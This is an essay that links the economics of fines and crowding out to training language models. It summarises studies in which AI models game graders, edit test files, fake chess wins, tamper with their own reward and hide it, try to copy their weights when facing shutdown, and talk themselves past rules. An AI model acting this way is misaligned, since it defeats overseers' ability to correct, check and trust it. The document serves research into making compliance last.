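A fine can also make people break a rule more often. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to wait with the children whose parents came late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six randomly chosen centres then began to fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for arriving at least ten minutes late. After twelve weeks of fines, they dropped the penalty without explanation, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

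These are the average numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

| | Before (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (5–16) | After (17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late arrivals by parents doubled under the fine and did not fall when the fine ended. Poor detection can't explain this, because the centres already recorded the names of late parents.

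One of Gneezy and Rustichini's two explanations is that the fine gave parents information. Their contract did not mention lateness, so they may have worried that a centre would eventually do something serious, such as expel their child. The fine suggested that nothing worse would happen, and parents did not forget this when the fine ended.

The other explanation is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a favour they shouldn't abuse, and the fine made it look like a service they could buy. The price was reasonable, given that a babysitter earned 15–20 shekels an hour and parents rarely arrived more than half an hour after closing time. To explain why parents kept arriving late after the fine was removed, Gneezy and Rustichini also have to assume that people go on treating something as a commodity once it has had a price. They could not tell which explanation was right.

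The remedy for lateness depends on which explanation is right. If parents had learned that nothing worse than the fine would happen, a centre could have added a serious penalty for repeated lateness. If they had stopped feeling guilty, it would have had to make them feel again that they were imposing on somebody.

The published results leave out a seventh centre with the fine, where lateness hardly changed. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998) include it in a preliminary draft with the same title. According to the published article, two of the original twelve centres had incomplete records. Including the seventh centre would make the averages 7.8, 14.9 and 16.8, so the main result does not depend on leaving it out.

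*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) repeated the experiment, again with ten centres. Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after it ended. The increase was largest among families who had already been late more often. However, people asked in a survey to imagine such a fine tend to say that it would make them more punctual and that they would go back to their old behaviour once it ended.

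A laboratory experiment supports the idea that a fine can become a price. Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do some work. Anyone who broke the agreement kept the money but left a partner with extra work. Fines paid to the partner had no effect on average, because selfish people kept the agreement more often while people who cared about others kept it less often. When the fine went to the experimenter instead, people who cared about others became more likely to keep the agreement, presumably because they could no longer see the fine as compensation for the partner.

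This doesn't match the daycare centres perfectly. There the fine went to the owner, and the teacher who stayed late got nothing extra.

### Crowding out

Intrinsic motivation is the wish to do something for its own sake, such as consideration for a teacher who wants to go home. Crowding out means that an outside incentive weakens this motivation. Suppose complying takes somebody 8 points of effort, and they comply whenever their reasons add up to more than 8 points.

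| | Intrinsic motivation | Incentive | Total | Complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Small fine | 5 | 2 | 7 | No |
| Large fine | 5 | 10 | 15 | Yes |
| After either fine ends | 5 | 0 | 5 | No |

A small fine fails immediately, as it did in the daycare centres, while a large one works until it is removed, so the loss of motivation becomes visible only then. The positive effects that Balliet and colleagues found are therefore compatible with crowding out, because they show that incentives usually outweigh any loss of motivation while they are in place.

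Rewards can cause the same problem. In another experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid everyone 60 shekels to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Some people got an extra 0.1, 1 or 3 shekels for each correct answer, and others heard nothing about extra pay. The group that got 0.1 shekels did worse than every other group, including the one with no extra pay.

Researchers disagree about how large crowding out is. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Extrinsic Incentives Jointly Predict Performance*, count more than four decades of research and nine earlier meta-analyses on the subject. In their own analysis, intrinsic motivation better predicted the quality of people's work, and incentives better predicted the quantity. They conclude that incentives and intrinsic motivation do not necessarily work against each other.

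Results also differ among experiments that continue after an incentive ends. Nakagawa and colleagues cite a public goods game in which cooperation fell below the level of the control groups after a temporary monetary incentive ended. Lefebvre and Stenger found no such fall. In *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior*, Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg (2025) describe earlier evidence on paying landowners to protect nature as mixed too.

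If crowding out is real, a mild penalty could have a longer-lasting effect than a severe one. In an experiment described in the 1998 daycare draft, Aronson and Carlsmith forbade children to play with a particular toy, threatening some with a mild punishment and others with a more severe one. They theorized that children who obey a mild threat, without the obvious reason that a severe one provides, may decide that the toy was not worth having. According to the draft, experiments of this kind partly support the theory. In rats, however, stronger shocks had longer-lasting effects.

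### When temporary payments build habits

Payments can also have useful effects that outlast them. Lefebvre and Stenger cite two studies, by Charness and Gneezy and by Acland and Levy, which found that paying people to exercise at a gym can build a habit. They also cite temporary energy-saving programmes in the United States and Brazil. People tended to keep using less electricity after these programmes ended, although the effect shrank.

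A likely reason is that the payment gets people past the hardest part. Someone who goes to a gym for a month gets fitter, learns to use the equipment and finds a convenient time, so the next visit takes less effort. A parent who collects a child on time for a month gains nothing similar. A player who contributes to a shared pot doesn't either, unless the players come to trust each other.

This would also explain why some temporary payments have no lasting effect. According to Lefebvre and Stenger, landowners often stop protecting nature when their payments end. If conservation means giving up income from the land every year, it doesn't get easier with practice.

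The gym studies show that payments can build habits, but they don't show that payments do this better than penalties. A fine for missing a session might also keep people attending through the first month. To find out which works better, researchers would have to pay one group for attending, fine another group the same amount for missing sessions, and follow both groups after the payments and fines stopped.

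### Changing the fine instead of the behaviour

People also game penalties deliberately. *How the design of cartel fines affects prices* (Engilbertsson, Onderstal and Treuren, 2025) studies firms that illegally agree to charge high prices. A regulator can base the fine on the firms' revenue, their profit, or the overcharge, which is how far their price exceeds the competitive one. In theory, firms that keep up the agreement will choose a different price under each type of fine.

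To see why, suppose a product's production cost and competitive price are both $20, and a cartel that charges p dollars sells 100 − p units.

| Expected fine | Most profitable price for the cartel |
|---|---|
| None | $60.00 |
| 20% of revenue | $62.50 |
| 20% of profit | $60.00 |
| $10 for each dollar of overcharge | $55.00 |

If a fine is based on revenue, a cartel does best by raising its price, because it then sells fewer units, takes in less revenue and pays a smaller fine. Customers end up worse off than if there were no fine. If the fine is based on the overcharge, the firms can lower it only by reducing the harm to customers. Engilbertsson and colleagues also predict that cartels are harder to sustain under this kind of fine.

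The revenue fine could still discourage firms from forming a cartel. But a cartel that already exists can reduce the fine without reducing the harm it does, just as a model can when it is penalized for how suspicious its reasoning looks.

### Which effects depend on social meaning

The gaming in the cartel example does not depend on guilt, trust or resentment. The firms only have to find the price that leaves them with the most money, and a model in training can likewise move towards whatever behaviour scores best. This kind of gaming should therefore also occur in AI systems.

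The daycare effect probably carries over less well to training models. The parents read a notice about the fine and drew conclusions about either the owner's leniency or the teacher's time. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty changes the probabilities of a model's responses, but the model usually isn't told that the behaviour is penalised.

That could change if the developer describes the penalty in the prompt. A language model learns from a lot of human writing about fines and prices, so it might treat "each test edit costs 0.2 points" as permission to edit the tests when the fix is worth more than that. Inoculation prompting already relies on a similar effect. Before any further training, a developer could check for this by giving the same model two prompts, one that only forbids test edits and one that also states the penalty, and comparing how often it edits the tests.

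Returning favours and taking revenge depend on a relationship with other people, and a model trained alone has no partner to repay. Incentives that cost the giver money may also lose their advantage. A player who gives up money to punish somebody shows that they care about the group, but a developer can subtract a point from a model's score for free, so the penalty isn't evidence of the same concern.

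Habits have a closer counterpart in model training, which also makes rewarded behaviour more likely. But a person's gym habit can grow stronger with each visit, even without payment, whereas a model with fixed weights does not become more compliant over a month of use.

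## Testing whether a language model's compliance lasts

A language model's weights are usually fixed in use, so a developer can't find out whether its compliance lasts just by waiting. The developer has to change something, such as the task, the wording of the prompt or the weights. The table describes four tests for the coding model that must leave its test files alone.

| Test | What the developer does | What failure looks like |
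|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Gives the model kinds of work it never saw in training, with loopholes left open | It leaves test files alone but cheats in other ways |
| Familiar cues | Adds wording, templates or file names from its training | It behaves well on ordinary prompts but cheats when the cue appears |
| Further training | Trains a copy on something else, then repeats the first two tests | Cheating returns |
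| Questions about the rule | Asks what the rule is and when it applies | It can't state the rule, or applies it where it shouldn't |

### New tasks

Models trained to cheat on harmless tasks can also misbehave in very different situations. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,073 short conversations in which a user set a harmless task and explained how they would grade it, for example by checking for polite phrases. The example responses did the task badly but scored well. In 94% of chess games, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 tried to fake a win by altering the game's software. It also sometimes tried to copy its weights when told that it would be shut down.

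This wider misbehaviour appeared after training on a broad mix of tasks, but not after training on the coding examples alone. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, so the experiment shows how far a habit of cheating can spread, but not how often reinforcement learning would produce such a habit.

A low rate of cheating on new tasks can also mean that the model doesn't know how to cheat. EleutherAI fine-tuned two models on 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on 13 others. When prompted to find exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The models were about equally able to cheat, but GPT-OSS was more inclined to. A developer can discover this difference only by running the test both with and without the request.

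The misbehaviour can be rare. In an older study, Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), researchers trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from agreeing with a user's politics to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that set its reward. The model tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in seven of those it also hid the tampering. A model trained only to be helpful never tampered in 100,000 trials.

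The researchers then trained the model to stop being sycophantic, which made tampering much rarer but did not eliminate it. General training in harmless behaviour, which many developers rely on, made no significant difference to the tampering. The set-up was artificial, since the researchers told the model it was in training and gave it a private space for planning.

A tampering rate of 45 in 32,768 is about 0.14%, and a test of 500 trials has about an even chance of missing it. If a model completes n independent trials without a violation, its true violation rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Completing 120 tasks without a violation therefore rules out only rates above roughly 2.5%. Ruling out a rate of 0.14% takes about 2,200 trials without a violation.

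Compliance can also spread to new tasks. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) came close to comparing how rewards and penalties affect this spread. Yu trained Qwen3-8B to carry out banking, travel and office tasks with software tools. Some of the text the model read contained instructions planted by an attacker. A program checked each action against a written policy, such as a rule against paying anyone the user had not named.

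Yu first fine-tuned the model on its own successful, compliant runs, which works much like a reward without a penalty. Yu then used DPO, with compliant runs as the preferred responses. The rejected responses were runs that broke the policy in one version and runs that failed without breaking it in another.

| Training | Runs with a violation, on new tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Compliant runs only | 28.8% |
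| Compliant runs, then DPO against failures without violations | 31.9% |
| Compliant runs, then DPO against violations | 10.3% |

Showing the model what to avoid made far more difference than showing it only what to do. Violations also fell, from 34.8% to 16.7%, on a set of tasks that had its own rules and that Yu had left out of training.

The program that chose the training examples also counted the violations, so it could have missed the same kinds of violation both times. But successful attacks, which the benchmark measured separately, also fell, from 12.4% to 0.5%. A bigger concern is that in one run, the model went from completing 64.3% of the travel tasks that required it to change something, such as a booking, to completing none, so it seems to have avoided violations there partly by not doing the tasks.

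### Prompts that resemble the training

A model can do well on new tasks and still misbehave when something in the prompt resembles its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Conditional misalignment*, using models trained to write insecure code. Such training can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model also misbehaves in ways unrelated to code, such as giving dangerous medical advice.

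Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary, helpful conversations. They asked it eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a piece of Python text, the figure rose to 22.3%. The instruction contained no harmful request and only made the prompt look more like the coding examples used in fine-tuning.

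A topic can also act as a cue. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes that contained poison whenever the dish contained fish. It answered ordinary questions normally, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

Later training in good conduct weakened the cue's effect but did not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that they had trained only on insecure code and fine-tuned it on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. Almost all its answers to the ordinary questions were then fine. With the coding instruction, 0.41% were still misaligned, compared with none from GPT-4o without either kind of training. These few misaligned answers appeared in the original training context, much as punished rats pressed the lever again in the box where they had learned to press it.

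Inoculation prompting can itself create cues that trigger a trained behavior. In one test, after training on data that included 90 answers matching details of Adolf Hitler's life, GPT-4.1 said it was Hitler in 31% of its answers when asked its name. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with an added instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when asked without that instruction, but did so almost every time when it was included.

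Some also did so when told never to adopt an unexpected character. This matters for a coding model trained with permission to edit its tests, because an instruction forbidding this uses nearly the same words. The developer should test the model with the original permission, the prohibition, and harmless prompts that share some of the wording.

The effect was weaker in conditions closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. After GPT-4.1 was trained to give false answers to trivia questions, repeating the inoculation prompt led to misaligned answers on other subjects 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training examples, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the examples reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. Dubiński and colleagues cite work at Anthropic in which inoculation reduced emergent misalignment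 by 75–90% during reinforcement learning. Their own experiments did not use reinforcement learning, so their highest figures may overstate the risk in that setting.

A developer who does not know which training data was bad is unlikely to guess the cue. But if the developer used a monitor during training, its records show which prompts led to violations. The developer can then write new tasks in the same format as those prompts, put the same tasks in a different format, and compare the results.

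### Further training on something harmless

Developers often retrain a finished model, for instance to improve its mathematics. This can undo earlier safety training even when the new material is harmless. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a model's safety remains after retraining, and whether the wording of its refusals affects the result.

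The researchers trained copies of three models on 9,000 ordinary requests and 1,000 harmful ones. Some copies learned to answer harmful requests with stock refusals, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help. Others learned to explain what was wrong with each request. The researchers then fine-tuned every copy on 10,000 ordinary instructions. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a harmful answer before and after this fine-tuning.

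| Model | Stock refusals | Specific explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49% → 75% | 29% → 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 24% → 87% | 11% → 70% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42% → 80% | 35% → 61% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the effects of training on specific explanations last better than those of training on stock refusals. Models trained on explanations were safer both before and after further training, but in Qwen and Mistral, harmful answers rose by about as much as they did with stock refusals. The rise was clearly smaller only in Llama. Much of the advantage therefore existed before the further training.

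Their account of why stock refusals are fragile is still plausible. Models learned a stock refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, and both required much larger changes to the model's output layer than a specific explanation did. A refusal learned this way may be an isolated habit with little connection to what the request means.

Even excellent compliance at the end of training did not always last. After DPO on pairs of safe and unsafe responses, another Mistral model gave harmful answers to only 0.06% of harmful requests, but this rose to 75% after the model was fine-tuned on ordinary instructions.

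The method of further training affects how much a model forgets. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama and Qwen models on one new task and measured the effect on their other abilities, including performance on two sets of safety problems. Supervised fine-tuning caused considerable forgetting. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task about as much or more, with no noticeable average loss elsewhere.

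In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found the same pattern in mathematics, science questions, tool use and a simulated robot. They could predict forgetting fairly well from the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the original model because it works with responses the model already gives. Supervised examples can pull the model much further away.

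Another team had attributed this advantage to penalties for wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested that explanation by running both kinds of training with and without negative scores. Training on the model's own fresh responses preserved earlier skills even without negative scores. This evidence concerns rewards and penalties in the later training, so it doesn't show whether a rule survives better when the developer first taught it with rewards or with penalties.

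A developer can also prepare a model for later changes. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes a method for training safe behaviour that persists when the model shifts slightly. The method preserved more of the safety score in Mistral and Qwen models during later fine-tuning. The evaluation covered later training on general instructions, on school mathematics, and by reinforcement learning for helpfulness. These three are a sensible minimum for this test, because a model could stay safe after one kind of training and not another.

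### Further training that rewards breaking the rule

Keeping a model close to its original version offers little protection when the new reward favours breaking the rules. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) first taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a written set of rules, including ones against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They used documents about the rules, example answers, and reinforcement learning in which a judge rewarded compliance. They then rewarded the model for breaking the rules.

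In one experiment, researchers rewarded answers to harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The original gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to 8% of these requests before training and 82% after 60 training steps. The models that had learned the rules reached 60% by then and had nearly caught up after 120 steps. Leaving out the rule against harm barely changed this delay, so that rule probably did not cause it.

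In 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers, the reasoning still referred to the rules but concluded that they did not apply, for example because a shiv (a makeshift knife) was only a small weapon. Such reasoning appeared in 34% of the original model's harmful answers after the same training. A monitor could look for it as an early sign that compliance is failing.

In the second experiment, which used coding tasks with exploitable scoring, both the original and the rule-trained models again learned to cheat. Devoting about a quarter of the training to questions that rewarded following the rules did not reduce the cheating. But the rule-trained models still cheated only about half as often as the original on the short writing and coding tasks from *School of Reward Hacks*, so their compliance lasted best on tasks unlike those that had rewarded cheating.

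Even before this training, the rule-trained models had cheated about as often as the original model on large software projects with contradictory tests, so they had little compliance to lose there. A developer who ran only the later test could easily blame the new rewards, when in fact the rule had never carried over to those projects. The test on new tasks should therefore come first.

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, got a more encouraging result at OpenAI. They devoted 5% of a model's reinforcement learning to conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution. They then fine-tuned it to give bad medical advice. It became worse at medical questions, as intended, but its average score on three broader measures of good behaviour fell by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while a comparison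 model's fell by 0.36.

The comparison model had no reinforcement learning, so the protection may have come from the other 95% of the training. The result also measures something different from the gpt-oss-20b result. The OpenAI model resisted the spread of bad behaviour to other subjects, but it was much less resistant to the behaviour that the fine-tuning directly taught.

A demanding version of this experiment would reward a copy of the coding model for passing tests that it can edit, with no penalty for editing them. Most models will probably start editing the tests eventually, so the useful measurement is how much training that takes, compared with a model that never learned the rule against it.

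### Questions about the rule

Asking a model about its rules is quick, but the answers can be misleading. METR found that a model can disavow cheating and still cheat. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, found a model that followed a rule but could not state it.

Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The prompts never mentioned the ban. One version learned from example recipes that used substitutes. Another learned through GRPO, with a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients it left out. Under GRPO, this reward gives the same training signal as a penalty for each banned ingredient.

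| | Untrained | Example recipes | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient lists that follow the ban | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Banned ingredients it lists as ones to avoid, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Says a chef would use at least one, for a traditional dish | 93% | 36% | 14% |

Both trained models followed the rule but could hardly ever list the ingredients it covered. This finding is firmer than the fall in reporting, because the untrained model had no ban to report and presumably named a few of those ingredients by chance.

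The answers to the question about a chef show that the models had mostly stopped mentioning the banned ingredients at all. If they had understood the ban as a rule for their own recipes, they could still have said that a chef would use butter. Agarwal suggests that GRPO caused more damage because its reward depended only on the absence of five ingredients, while the example recipes also contained a lot of ordinary cooking knowledge.

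Attempts to fix this had little success. Adding 20 examples in which the model listed its banned ingredients did not improve its lists, and lowered compliance from 90% to 78%. Agarwal also tried rewarding the model for avoiding the ingredients in its own recipes and including them when describing a chef's, but the model ended up using them almost everywhere.

The trained model could still describe its own behaviour when the question was worded differently. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would personally use, its answers were right 87.8% of the time about whether each banned ingredient would appear in its recipes, compared with 77.4% for always guessing the usual outcome for each ingredient. Because wording matters, a developer should ask in several ways.

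A coding model could overlearn its rule in the same way. To check, a developer can ask the model whether it may edit the tests, ask how a programmer would update them when the requirements change, and then give it a task where the user explicitly wants them updated. A model that refuses the last request has learned to avoid test files, which is broader than the intended rule. The experiments above used one small model and a harmless rule, so they show that the problem can occur, but not how common it is.

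### An experiment to compare rewards with penalties

No published experiment seems to have trained one copy of a model to follow a rule with rewards alone and another with penalties alone, then compared how long each kept following it. Zhu et al. and Tang et al. separated the two signals, but they measured problem-solving, not whether a rule survived later training. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) does the same, and reports that either signal can work when a model is already good at a task, while rewards work better when it is not. Yu's compliant-only training has no penalty-only counterpart.

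In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) propose an experiment that could provide most of the design for a test of whether compliance lasts. They would train a language model in a setting where people reward it for weighing its task against a rule of conduct, then move it to a "sandbox" that rewards only finishing the task. They would also reverse the order, vary the length of each stage, and raise the value of the task to see whether the model becomes more likely to break the rule.

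Their theory makes a testable prediction. Suppose a simple learner keeps count of what it has seen rewarded. If it sees compliance rewarded n times and then violations rewarded k times, its chance of violating is roughly k/(n + k), which reaches 50% when k equals n.

The first violation comes much sooner, because the small chances add up. Over the first K exposures to the sandbox, they total about K²/(2n), so the probability of no violation is about e^(−K²/(2n)). This probability falls to one half when K = √(2n ln 2), or about 1.18√n.

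| Times it saw compliance rewarded | Exposures for an even chance of a first violation | Exposures until it violates half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 100 |
| 400 | 24 | 400 |
| 1,600 | 47 | 1,600 |

Quadrupling compliance training therefore only doubles the time to the first violation. A developer who cares about every violation gets much less benefit from extra training than one who cares about the model's usual behaviour.

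Memory also matters in the theory. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict which action would be rewarded. Networks that kept training on their whole history violated the rule 12% of the time after 21 sandbox exposures per situation, while those that trained only on the latest observation violated it more than 97% of the time after 3.5 exposures.

Language models may behave differently from the simple learner. The simple learner can learn that violations are rewarded without committing one, while a model in reinforcement learning usually has to break the rule to receive the reward.

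The proposal varies the training method, the memory and the order of the two environments, but does not compare rewards with penalties. The following version would add that comparison:

1. Start with a coding model that already edits its tests in perhaps a quarter of its responses, so that there are plenty of examples of both behaviours.
2. Train one set of copies by scoring +1 for each response that leaves the tests alone and ignoring the rest. Train another by scoring −1 for each edit and ignoring the rest. A third set gets both signals. Use these scores without subtracting a group average.
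3. Check every response exactly, so that missed violations can't explain the results, and stop training each copy once its edits fall to the same low rate, such as 1%.
4. Run the tests on new tasks, familiar cues and questions about the rule.
5. Train some copies on harmless material and others with a reward only for passing tests they can edit. Include copies that never learned the rule.
6. Record how many responses it takes before the first edit, and before half of the responses contain edits. Also record how many bugs each copy fixes honestly, since a model that stops trying will edit few tests.

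If the violation rates are not matched in the third step, the copy with the lower rate can seem far more durable simply because it had fewer chances to learn that cheating is rewarded. Suppose each step of the later training uses 1,000 responses. A copy that edits tests 1% of the time will produce about ten rewarded edits in the first training step, while a copy that does so 0.001% of the time will produce about one every 100 training steps.

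But a developer may also want to know which signal makes violations rarer for the same amount of training, and matching the violation rates hides this. A second comparison could give every copy the same number of scored responses and let the violation rates differ. If penalties did worse than rewards in this comparison but equally well at matched rates, the cause would be how rare each method had made violations. If penalties also did worse at matched rates, the type of signal itself would matter. Each comparison would need around ten runs per condition, because averages over three runs were unreliable in the LeetCode experiments.
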